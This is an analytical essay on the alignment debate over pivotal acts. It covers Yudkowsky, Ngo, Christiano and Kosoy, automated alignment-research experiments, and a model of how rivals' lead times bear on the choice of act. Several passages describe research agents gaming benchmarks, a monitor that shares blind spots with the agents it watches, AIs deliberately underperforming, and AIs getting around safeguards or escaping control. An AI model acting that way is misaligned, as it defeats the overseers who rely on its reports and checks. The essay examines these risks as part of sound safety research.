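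Investors are interested in enhancement anyway. Olson (2026) reports in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* that Musk planned to make more Neuralink chips in 2026 so that people could keep pace with superintelligent AI that might go wrong. Existing devices mostly help patients move or speak. One software consultancy put its profits into brain-computer interfaces, partly to help solve alignment, and later expanded its direct work on alignment because it had come to expect AGI sooner.

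Enhancement also assumes that people keep decent values as they become much more intelligent. One commenter argued that anyone who believes this should find it easier to believe that developers can align an AI directly. Another saw the two problems as separate, because people already have roughly the right values and need more intelligence, which is a problem for biology, while an AI has the intelligence and needs the values.

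### AI that does alignment research

In the September 2021 conversation, Ngo suggested discussing a pivotal act in which an AI would "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can". Yudkowsky thought this would require extreme levels of alignment. He hoped to survive by using a superintelligence only for engineering, which he already considered lethally dangerous. An AI that solved alignment would also have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he considered both even more dangerous. He thought anyone who could safely build such an AI could first carry out some other pivotal act using less advanced alignment.

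Ngo called this a crux. Alignment research looked to him like solving intellectual problems, which seemed safer than pursuing outcomes in the world. He thought an AI trained mainly to make predictions could understand the world better than people do and still be much less inclined to act on it. Yudkowsky replied that everything an AI outputs affects the world, whatever its programmers call the task.

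Yudkowsky and Ngo came closer to agreement on mathematics. Yudkowsky granted that an AI might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by combining a vast number of shallow patterns, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. But he saw no significant overlap between that and helping with alignment. Ngo had in mind a stronger system that understood mathematics more deeply than people do but had no goals in the outside world.

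Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which passed independent checks in November 2026, is some evidence for Ngo's view, because AI has become very good at mathematics without trying to take over the world. AI also now writes a great deal of AI code, one of the two activities that worried Yudkowsky, and no catastrophe has followed. But Yudkowsky was warning about systems that could solve alignment on their own, and no existing system can do that.

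AI companies have made automated research an explicit goal. In autumn 2025 OpenAI said it wanted an automated research intern by September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company met that goal with a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it says could also be an automated alignment researcher. People at the company still set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

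Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents now do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called AI an "alien mind" and said he hoped for a slowdown. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is the main difficulty with this target, because the same automated researcher can work on alignment or on making AI more powerful.

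Anthropic has published more detailed experiments. In October 2025 it released Petri, an open-source tool that tests models for misaligned behaviour in simulated conversations. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described a team of nine Claude agents working on a problem that resembles people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and the agents look for ways to train a stronger model on those labels. The score is the performance gap recovered:

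PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means the bad labels did no harm. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

The agents also found ways to cheat. On mathematics problems, for example, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they could score well without solving the problem the researchers had set. When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspected that they had not elicited enough from the model, but they also noted that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of particular datasets and models.

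A larger experiment in August had better results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the problem. On deception they closed 85% on average, while the proposals of six experienced researchers closed 20%. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison favours the agents, because the people had at most eight hours and could not revise their methods after seeing results. In one run on deception, Claude made more than 150 attempts.

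Anthropic also tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training, and closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. This is the closest test so far of whether each generation of AI can align the next.

All these experiments used problems with a score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that the most important parts of alignment research do not have one. It distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can verify the answer, from fuzzy ones, where they may reasonably disagree. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is also systematically wrong. Deciding whether a new AI is safe to release is fuzzy because nobody can safely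 test a possibly dangerous AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm.

Their argument holds even if the AI is not hostile. Developers train research agents partly on human approval, so the remaining errors are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, and produce so much work that reviewers may rush.

Even correct papers can lead to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten experiments has a 50% chance of exposing an AI that is secretly pursuing its own goal. If the experiments are independent, the AI gets past all ten about one time in a thousand. But if they all rely on the same theory of how AIs behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is false and every experiment worthless, the AI gets past all ten about one time in ten.

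Yueh-Han and colleagues cite this argument as a reason for choosing problems where a benchmark can measure whether a fix works. That choice makes their experiment safer but leaves the disputed part of the job untested. They also acknowledge that they did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. Their check for cheating has a weakness of the kind that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Claude Opus 4.8 found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts (2.4%), but the agents it was monitoring were also Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have shared their blind spots.

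Automated alignment research looks best as a target act on the criteria that Bensinger's rule leaves out, since it is politically acceptable and does not directly hurt anyone. It does worse on sufficiency, because careless developers would still have to adopt whatever the AI discovered. Automation may even help those developers more than it helps alignment researchers. Bowkis and colleagues note that progress in making AI more capable is usually measurable, so that work is easier to automate than alignment research.

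### Objections to choosing the minimal act

Some critics think MIRI is minimising the wrong thing. One argued on LessWrong that the first AGI should be the least dangerous system that people can meaningfully align, whether or not it can stop rivals. People could then use what they learned to build a stronger one. An AGI that has to stop every rival needs far more power, and the critic predicted that such a system would fail to shut down in time and destroy the world. If it did shut down, the public would be furious, and its makers would be tempted to restart it to protect themselves and end up ruling as tyrants. Rivals who heard about the plan would also have a reason to hurry.

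In *Two clarifications*, MIRI answers that a minimal system must also be thoroughly aligned. That addresses the charge of neglecting alignment but not the objection to the threshold. The strongest AI that people know how to align might be weaker than the weakest AI that could end the acute risk period. No act would then be both sufficient and safe to attempt, so the rule would not pick one. Bensinger has said that a project must first of all avoid destroying the world itself, and that he does not want anyone to rush into a half-baked plan. If no sufficient act were safe, he and the critic would both tell the developers not to launch. They would still disagree about whether a weaker AGI is worth building, which depends largely on how soon rivals would catch up.

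Another objection accepts the rule but disputes which acts are easy. In these debates, putting a strawberry on a plate stands for a narrow physical task. An alignment researcher argued that this could be harder to specify than helping a person get what they want. What an agent wants is a natural concept and may have a fairly short mathematical description. "Put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" is more complicated than it sounds, because it depends on everything that counts as "undesirable". In the researcher's method, the AI would look for the agents that existed before it was switched on and work out their goals. Tampering with people afterwards would not make this easier, because it would not change what they had wanted before.

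Yudkowsky replied that the argument would be right if people had neat, known goals. In practice, he said, developers would have to learn human preferences from data gathered while the AI was safely weak, then rely on the result when the AI was much smarter and facing situations unlike any in the data. Human raters could not settle doubtful cases, because a powerful AI might fool them. He thought corrigibility would be far easier to train.

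Bensinger was less sure that the narrow task was easier in principle, but he could not see anybody getting an AI to pursue humanity's deeper wishes within a few months or years of the first AGI, whereas a limited task might just be possible in that time. He also thought that a 95% correct version of the ambitious project carried a much greater risk of creating enormous suffering than a 95% correct version of the limited one. Another participant replied that an AI that is always within 5% of what people want would do well, but one that is wildly wrong in 5% of situations would be dangerous.

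The same participant doubted that developers could define "limited impact" without telling the AI a lot about human values, since it has to know which changes people care about. Bensinger suggested limiting what the AI thinks about instead. It might consider only a small volume of space, perhaps a sealed box in Antarctica, and build one machine there. The participant answered that an AI working hard inside a one-metre cube, and ignoring everything else, might release as much heat as a nuclear weapon. Bensinger agreed that this would be frightening if the AI were as intelligent as physics allows, but he was imagining one only slightly smarter than people, with operators watching for dangerous by-products. He thought the operators would have a good chance of noticing them, because an AI that never thought about the outside world would not be trying to hide anything. But he did not know of any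 research that would give developers this kind of control over what an AI thinks about.

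## Could a safely weak AI be enough?

Most target acts call for an AI that would be disastrous if its developers got its goals wrong. A project could avoid much of that danger with an act that needed only a weak AI, one that could do no serious harm whatever its goals. Yudkowsky calls such an act a pivotal weak act. It must stop every other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and it must be something people can't already do without the AI. In *AGI Ruin* he says that nobody has named one because none exists, and that there was never any reason to expect one.

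His argument has four premises:

1. Stopping everyone else from building a dangerous AGI takes a great deal of power.
2. If people could do it by themselves, they could do it now. They can't, so the AI has to work out things that people could not.
3. An AI that can do this is not safe merely because it is weak. Its builders have to make it safe by design.
4. Skill at one hard task brings skill at others, so developers cannot train in the useful abilities and leave out the dangerous ones.

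The argument compares two levels of ability: the lowest level at which an AI can carry out some pivotal act, and the level at which weakness alone no longer keeps an AI harmless. A pivotal weak act exists only if the first level is below the second. Premises 1 and 2 are reasons to think the first level is high, and premises 3 and 4 are reasons to think the second is low. A single scale of ability is a simplification, since an AI could be far ahead of people in chemistry and far behind them in politics. Because of premise 4, Yudkowsky thinks this makes little difference.

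### How much power the act needs

Yudkowsky tests proposals by asking how they would stop the next lab. He considered letting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to give everybody scientifically literate arguments. He thought this would be cool, but he expected Facebook's AI lab to destroy the world six months later anyway. If somebody stopped Facebook, he expected an eager open-source group to destroy the world within a year. Melting all the GPUs would work, and he calls it a mild overestimate of the power required. He admits that if it were the minimal act, he could no longer say he doesn't advocate it.

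Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that no single act has to be pivotal. Aligned AI systems can reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating the risk convincingly, and by using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. Free energy means easy opportunities, such as badly guarded computers or inventions that nobody has made yet. If aligned systems already run the factories and guard the networks, a new unaligned AI has much less to exploit.

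In an exchange on LessWrong, Bensinger objected that equal ability does not help if attackers have the advantage. He thought that even if people could align systems exactly as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones, they would have to carry out a pivotal act immediately or die. Christiano compared this to saying that terrorists "just happen" not to have found a way to kill everyone. He expected the balance between attack and defence to shift gradually, and states to respond with protective technology, laws and treaties. He granted that the world might eventually need a strong central government, but thought AI would change so much first that people today did not need to plan for it.

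Much therefore depends on whether attack is easier than defence. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, a LessWrong post, points out that if defence is at least as easy, building defences makes as much sense as striking first. But if people could easily defend against tiny self-copying machines, a hostile superintelligence would use another weapon, so defenders would need an advantage in every field it might turn to. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that better network security probably wouldn't be enough, because somebody could tell an AGI to hide, secretly build its own factories, and keep improving until it had an attack that worked.

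Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who is mostly critical of Christiano's position, shares some of his dislike of the term "pivotal act". Kosoy's *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests speaking of an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI, which leaves open what form the system takes. Such a system would only have to stop a hostile AGI from winning, which is a more modest demand than stopping everyone from building AGI. But it would have to do so indefinitely, and Kosoy still thinks this would take an aligned AI of considerable ability.

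### Things people could do but don't

Yudkowsky's second premise assumes that rival developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who want to stop them. If so, anything that beats them must be something those people could not have worked out alone.

The premise leaves out work that people understand well but don't have enough labour to do. Securing the world's important software, for example, requires no idea that a person could not have had. Suppose, for illustration, that it would take two million years of expert labour. Ten thousand experts would need two centuries. A million copies of an AI no better than an average expert would need six months, because they could work day and night, about four times human hours.

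Christiano thinks AI's high speed and low cost could transform the world well before AI understands much of that world better than people do. He also expects early systems to manage impressive technical projects by training on small tasks with quick feedback, then combining those skills in large collaborations that at first include many people. This is his reply to Yudkowsky's argument that developers cannot train an AI for a pivotal act by safe repetition, because they cannot try to melt GPUs and fail a thousand times. If Christiano is right, the AI only has to practise the parts of the act. But an AI can do every part well and still put them together badly, and the developers would discover this only during the real attempt.

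Another drawback of cheap labour is that rivals can buy it too. One reader asked Christiano whether an AI half as capable as the one that ends the world would just make that one arrive earlier. He answered that future AI could automate both his own job and the jobs of people making AI more powerful, and that he wanted the good work to speed up as much as the dangerous work. An equal speedup would not be enough for a pivotal weak act, because the extra labour would have to help the defenders more than it helped everyone else.

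Yudkowsky's premise also treats political will as fixed. Governments could already do many things about AI that they choose not to do, and a weak AI might change their minds just by frightening them. Christiano admits that a policy such as restricting powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he still thinks it much more likely than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's survival. Assuming fixed political will leaves a serious gap in the argument, because an AI that only demonstrates a danger doesn't need to be able to defeat anyone. Yudkowsky has an answer in the Twitter example, where better public understanding leaves the next lab free to carry on. His answer works if that understanding never leads to enforcement, which is a prediction about politics more than about AI.

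The lack of published candidates is weak evidence too. A writer who went through Yudkowsky's list point by point was not convinced that every pivotal act is as hard as melting GPUs. People can think dangerous thoughts without help from AI, the writer reasoned, but the writer would not publish such an idea and assumed others wouldn't either. Yudkowsky keeps his preferred act secret, although he does not think a weak AI could carry it out.

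### Between useful and dangerous

Yudkowsky's sponge is passively safe because nobody has to do anything to keep it from causing harm. He compares an AGI carrying out a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators maintain its safety features. He thinks an AI becomes dangerous quite early, and that one substantially smarter than people could probably escape their control if they just read its output.

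Some readers think an AI could be useful below that point. One imagined asking a language model for a textbook on alignment as good as one that ten copies of the mathematician Terence Tao could write in twenty years. Experts would check it, and the operators could reset the model and ask for more textbooks to compare. The reader argued that people evolved to resist manipulation but not to do mathematics, so an AI that improved evenly at everything would overtake them in mathematics long before it could fool them.

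Others replied that this textbook is a bad choice because of its subject. Alignment is largely about agents that might deceive their makers, so an AI that wrote well about it would have to understand deception. A good design must also be secure, which requires thinking like an attacker. The first reader answered that breaking into systems and deceiving people are separate skills, and that many human experts have only the first.

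Christiano also expects an AI trained mainly for research, with tools and teamwork designed for research, to become superhuman at research sooner than at persuasion. He doubts that AIs would hide their abilities while waiting for a chance to cause trouble, because training constantly rewards impressive work and so weeds out AIs that hold back. Kosoy's review describes an exception, in which an AI trained in a field with plenty of data can fail on purpose when developers use it in a field with little. Alignment research is a field with little data, at least where nobody can score the answers.

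Kosoy also cites Yudkowsky's point that if engineers overlook something important in a rocket's design, the rocket is much more likely to explode than to become more fuel-efficient. Uncertainty about where the dangerous level begins is therefore a reason to stay well below it, which leaves less room for a useful AI. In a comment under the review, Yudkowsky said that neither experimenting on weak, passively safe systems nor clever theory would solve alignment. He advised people to "back off and augment", meaning that they should stop building AI and first make themselves more intelligent.

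### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars is about what an AI *can* do. He accepts that developers might build an AI that drives red cars expertly and refuses to drive blue ones, but not that they might build one that drives red cars expertly and is unable to drive blue ones.

Yudkowsky's evidence is that general skills keep turning up where specialised ones would have been enough. The human brain has a visual cortex but no region for designing cars, yet people design cars. Years earlier, he had debated this with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training in many areas. Language models such as GPT-3 then turned out to be more general than even Yudkowsky had argued. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints material from the online resources for MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the same idea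 to safety. It argues that solving a difficult problem means finding ways around obstacles, and that a programmer's safeguards are also obstacles, so an AI that is good at solving difficult problems will also be good at getting around safeguards.

Ngo replied in 2021 that people are a misleading example, because evolution shaped them to survive and compete, and hardly at all to do science. An AI as good as Einstein at science should therefore be much easier to build than one as good as Einstein at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but he expected Ngo to keep overestimating how good an AI could get at science before it also became able to take over the world. He thought an AI with the intelligence of a village idiot, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about an AI at Einstein's level.

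In a later discussion, Ngo listed increasingly ambitious tasks for an AI: beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer, solving alignment and taking over the galaxy. For each task, one can argue that an AI good enough to do it would have to be a dangerous agent. The argument is clearly wrong about chess, and Ngo guessed that it was also wrong about the Riemann hypothesis, though he was willing to concede it for taking over the galaxy. Because the argument is the same for every task, it can't be used to identify where on the list the danger starts. Another participant suggested that this depends on how hard the task is and how entangled it is with the outside world. On this view, a safe system could probably prove the Riemann hypothesis because the problem, though very hard, is isolated.

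The ladder shows a weakness in the car example. Red and blue cars differ only in color, which has no bearing on driving. Proving theorems and running a company require quite different knowledge, and Yudkowsky and Ngo disagree about whether they also share some deeper skill.

### The Riemann proof as a test

For decades, proving the Riemann hypothesis was a standard example of a seemingly harmless request with a terrible result. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes an AI that is given this request and turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. The story may go back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

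When the real proof came in November 2026, nothing of the kind happened. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, places the proof at the end of six extraordinary months. In May OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, and in September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, called arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics. Skilled forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

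In 2021 Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether his view ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everybody. Such AIs now exist. Yudkowsky answered that his view ruled out very little, so the proof does not refute him, but Ngo was right to put the Riemann hypothesis on the safe part of the ladder. People also did not have to supply all the persistence. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises an article in which Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

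The proof is much weaker evidence that developers can leave out dangerous abilities, because nobody had left them out. Claude is a general model that also writes software and runs alignment experiments. In Yudkowsky's analogy, it can drive the blue car as well as the red one, and it has not used the blue car to hurt anyone. This is encouraging evidence about how the AI behaves, but it doesn't show that an AI can be made safe by keeping it weak.

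In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) is reassured that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the real world, because this gives people powerful help while they can still control it. Snider calls this order luck, since the labs were training for both abilities at once. If it was luck, AI can become able to act independently without any sign of the change in its mathematical results.

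Williams raises the opposite possibility, that the skill does not spread far beyond mathematics and coding, and that models will solve the hardest problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Premise 4 would then look much weaker. But a pivotal weak act would be no more likely, because an AI with such narrow skills probably couldn't defend the world. Such an act would require the AI's skill to spread to the useful tasks but not to the dangerous ones.

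Mathematics supplies an excellent example of getting superhuman work from an AI without trusting it. The AI's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers certified the proof's 17 million lines within about a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several separately written programs then checked an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

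Christiano had predicted something like this, arguing that in virtually every field checking a result is much easier than producing it. Kosoy's review gives a reason why mathematics may be a special case. A reader can check a formal proof one step at a time, but a complicated argument in ordinary language may require learning a new way of thinking, which nobody can do by reading only a small piece of it. Volunteers could check the Riemann proof because mathematicians had agreed on precisely what it had to prove, but nobody has written a comparable statement of what it means for an AI to be safe.

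Even a complete set of such proofs would not stop a careless lab, and the methods behind them may help it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's reaction. He called the hypothesis the canary in the coal mine that people had named in advance. He expects the same methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, but the company could reach that with the same equipment.

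### How long a weak AI stays useful

A weak AI can help only until somebody builds a dangerous one. Christiano expects this period to be productive. He thinks AI will gradually get better at improving itself, and that by the time it can double the pace of AI research, it will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research.

Kosoy doubts both claims. Like Bowkis and colleagues, Kosoy suspects that success is easier to measure in AI research than in alignment, so the two need not speed up together. And progress may not stay gradual. Christiano had modelled AI progress with the equation

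dx/dt = x²

where *x* is the level of AI and *t* is time. The more advanced AI is, the faster it improves, and *x* becomes infinite after a finite time, although the curve is smooth until then. Kosoy's review suggests using two such curves and following whichever is higher. One represents AI that helps researchers in ordinary ways, and the other represents AI designed specifically to improve itself, which starts lower but climbs more steeply.

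One way to write this is to give each curve its own constant *k*, so that dx/dt = kx². The time left before *x* becomes infinite is then 1/(kx). Suppose the first curve has ten years left when the second overtakes it, and *k* is five times as large on the second. The two kinds of AI have equal abilities at that moment, so comparing their abilities would show no difference, but the second curve has only two years left.

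## How do deadlines change the choice?

A project with two years left before rivals catch up may have to choose a different act from a project with ten. Some acts take a long time to build and check, and even an excellent plan fails if a careless rival builds dangerous AI before anyone carries it out.

The choice of act depends on three periods of time. *Lead time* runs from when the first project reaches a dangerous level of AI until rivals reach it. *Working time* is how long the project needs to build its act, check it and carry it out. *Bought time* is how long the act keeps the danger away. The working time has to fit within the lead time, and the bought time has to be long enough for people to finish what they needed it for, which is usually solving alignment in full.

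A plan that would gain fifty years is no use to a project that has a one-year lead and needs three years to carry it out. Even a project with a long lead gains little from destroying the world's AI chips if people can replace them within a year.

Some acts extend one time limit without changing the others. Yudkowsky's fifty uploaded researchers, running at 10,000 times normal speed, would not slow down any rival lab. But if the nearest rival were six months away, the researchers would experience those six months as 5,000 years.

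### How long is the lead?

In the 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky's best case of three months to two years assumed that people had already overcome many other social difficulties. It also assumed that every developer with AGI would choose not to scale it up to the point where it would destroy the world, so the range does not describe one project's head start. A project would have less time if its nearest rival did not hold back.

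In 2022 he estimated that five other developers would be able to destroy the world two years after the first could. That estimate describes a later point, when several developers already have this ability. If the five gained it at even intervals, the earliest of them would have it about five months after the first developer. He did not derive either figure from data.

Some data now show that the leading companies are very close together, though the data cover existing models and not dangerous ones. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the general index kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon, tied with another Claude model behind them, was the closest Google had come to the lead since February. A month later, Anthropic's chief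 executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Open-weight models also matter because anybody can download and run them, so once one is dangerous, a project can no longer count its rivals. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, identified the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each major open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Older releases such as Llama 3.1 405B (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days) fall in a similar range, so the lag shows no obvious trend since 2024.

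The lag also depends on the skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open model performs about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, and gives a lag of about 4.4 months. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open models can. For open models, it doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but two fitted curves are weak evidence for that forecast.

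None of these figures is a direct estimate of the lead that a project with dangerous AI would have. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case open models are further behind than they look. Rivals also learn from what the leaders release. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post believed that Chinese companies had begun to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation (training one model on another's outputs) much harder. A leader that kept its dangerous model private would give rivals even less to copy.

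Theft could shorten the lead at any moment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues warn in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. With the recipe, a rival a year behind would need only enough computers and time to run the training, and if it also had the model, it could skip the training.

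The same update, from the AI Futures Project, is mainly about when the lead clock will start. METR, which evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted these figures into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 was under 4% in the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lose its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

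The simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and most of them extrapolate a trend that is only months old. Still, a project that has not yet chosen its pivotal act may have to do so within about a year.

Faster progress can also lengthen or shorten the lead, depending on who speeds up. Suppose a rival is three months behind. If only the leader doubles its pace for a year, it makes two years' worth of ordinary progress, and the rival then needs 15 months to reach the same point. If both double their pace on the same day, the rival covers the distance between them in half the time, so the lead shrinks to six weeks. METR's estimate is for Anthropic alone, so it can't show which of these is happening.

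### Speed against reliability

An illustrative model shows how the lead can decide between two acts. Suppose that an act succeeds with probability *p* if the project finishes it, and takes *t* months. Rivals arrive after *L* months on average, at a constant rate, which means that however long they have already taken, they are just as likely to arrive in the coming month as in any earlier one. The value of the act is then

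value = p × e^(−t/L)

The second factor is the chance that no rival arrives before the project finishes. Each month of work reduces the act's remaining value by about 8% if *L* is 12 months, and by about 15% if *L* is 6 months.

Act A is quick and unreliable, and act B is slower and twice as likely to work. All the numbers are invented.

| | Act A | Act B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if finished (*p*) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
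| Months needed (*t*) | 10 | 16 |
| Value if rivals take 12 months on average | 0.130 | 0.158 |
| Value if rivals take 6 months on average | 0.057 | 0.042 |

B is the better choice with the longer lead and A with the shorter one. They are equal when

L = (16 − 10) / ln(0.6 / 0.3) ≈ 8.7 months

Only the difference in working time and the ratio of the two probabilities enter this calculation. A setback that adds three months to both acts therefore makes both less likely to succeed, but does not change which one is better. (Changing from A to B after work has begun is another matter, since much of the work on A may be useless for B.)

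The leads Amodei describes fall on both sides of 8.7 months. An American project that worried only about Chinese labs might have 6 to 12 months and could reasonably choose either act. If it also considered the other American companies dangerous, it would have a few months at most and should choose A. So the project has to decide which rivals it considers careless before it can know how much time it has.

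The same reasoning applies to checking. If an act has a 30% chance of working, another month of checks is worth the delay only if it raises that chance to about 33% when *L* is 12, or to more than 35% when *L* is 6. Under a short deadline, a project would be right to skip checks that anybody with more time would insist on, though this conclusion depends on some things the formula leaves out.

### What the formula leaves out

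Rivals may not arrive at a constant rate. Suppose the project knows that they will arrive in exactly 12 months. Then A, which takes 10 months, is the only act it can finish in time. The formula favours B for an average of 12 months because there is a 26% chance that rivals take longer than 16 months. A project that knows fairly precisely when rivals will arrive may therefore choose differently from one that expects the same average but is very unsure.

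The formula also ignores how much time each act buys. If A bought enough time only half as often as B, A would be worth half as much, and the switch would come at 4.3 months instead of 8.7. The formula also treats *L* as fixed, although rivals might hurry if they learned of a plan to stop them.

The formula's worst omission is the harm that a hurried act can do. It assigns a value of zero both when the act fails and when rivals get there first, so it treats causing a disaster the same as coming second. This is nearly right for Yudkowsky, who expects everybody to die in either case, but badly wrong for someone who thinks humanity has a fair chance without a pivotal act.

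To see how much this matters, let *s* be the chance that things go well if no project completes an act. Assume, harshly, that every failed attempt is a catastrophe. Trying an act then changes humanity's chances by

(p − s) × e^(−t/L)

If *s* is 0.1, A is still slightly better than B with a six-month lead, though the two acts are now equal at 6.5 months. That value is about as high as MIRI's leadership would put *s* without an aggressive response from governments. If *s* is 0.5, roughly Karnofsky's figure, A makes things worse however long the lead is. With a six-month lead, A lowers the chance of a good outcome by nearly four percentage points, while B raises it by less than one.

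A short deadline is therefore a good reason to accept a less reliable act only for people who already think the world is very likely to end without a pivotal act. Everyone else should want the act to be more likely to work than the world is to survive without it, however short the deadline is.

### How long does the work take?

Nobody knows how long a real pivotal act would take. The closest substitutes are estimates of how long people need to make very advanced AI safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on alignment. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers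 can now study those behaviors.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) considers this far too optimistic. The AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI helps with the safety research, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that.

The work takes longer than the lead on either estimate. With *t* at 24 months, the upper end of Amodei's range, the chance of finishing before rivals arrive is 14% if they take a year on average and 2% if they take six months. A pivotal act is supposed to take less time than this, because under the minimality principle developers should align an AI for one limited job. The project can also do some of the work before its lead begins, and only the rest counts towards *t*. But some checks need the dangerous system itself, so they have to wait until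 it exists.

Anthropic has tried to give itself more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation to control the speed of AI development and described steps the company had taken on its own. One was to delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to guard its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

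The AI Futures Project modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had lost anything, since it might have just finished pretraining some models and already been about to use its computers for later stages of training. Another replied that somebody inside Anthropic would expose the company if it were using such a public promise as cover for racing ahead.

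Amodei compares the delay with the gaps between companies, while Lifland compares it with the date on which AI becomes dangerous. Lifland's low figure is encouraging for a project that wants time to check its work. If the full six weeks came out of a six-month lead, then by the formula above, the delay would be justified only if it raised an act's chance of success from 30% to about 38%. If Anthropic's own progress slips by only three days, an increase to 30.5% would be enough. Six weeks of better security and alignment work could plausibly achieve that. But the delay would give the rest of the world almost no extra time.

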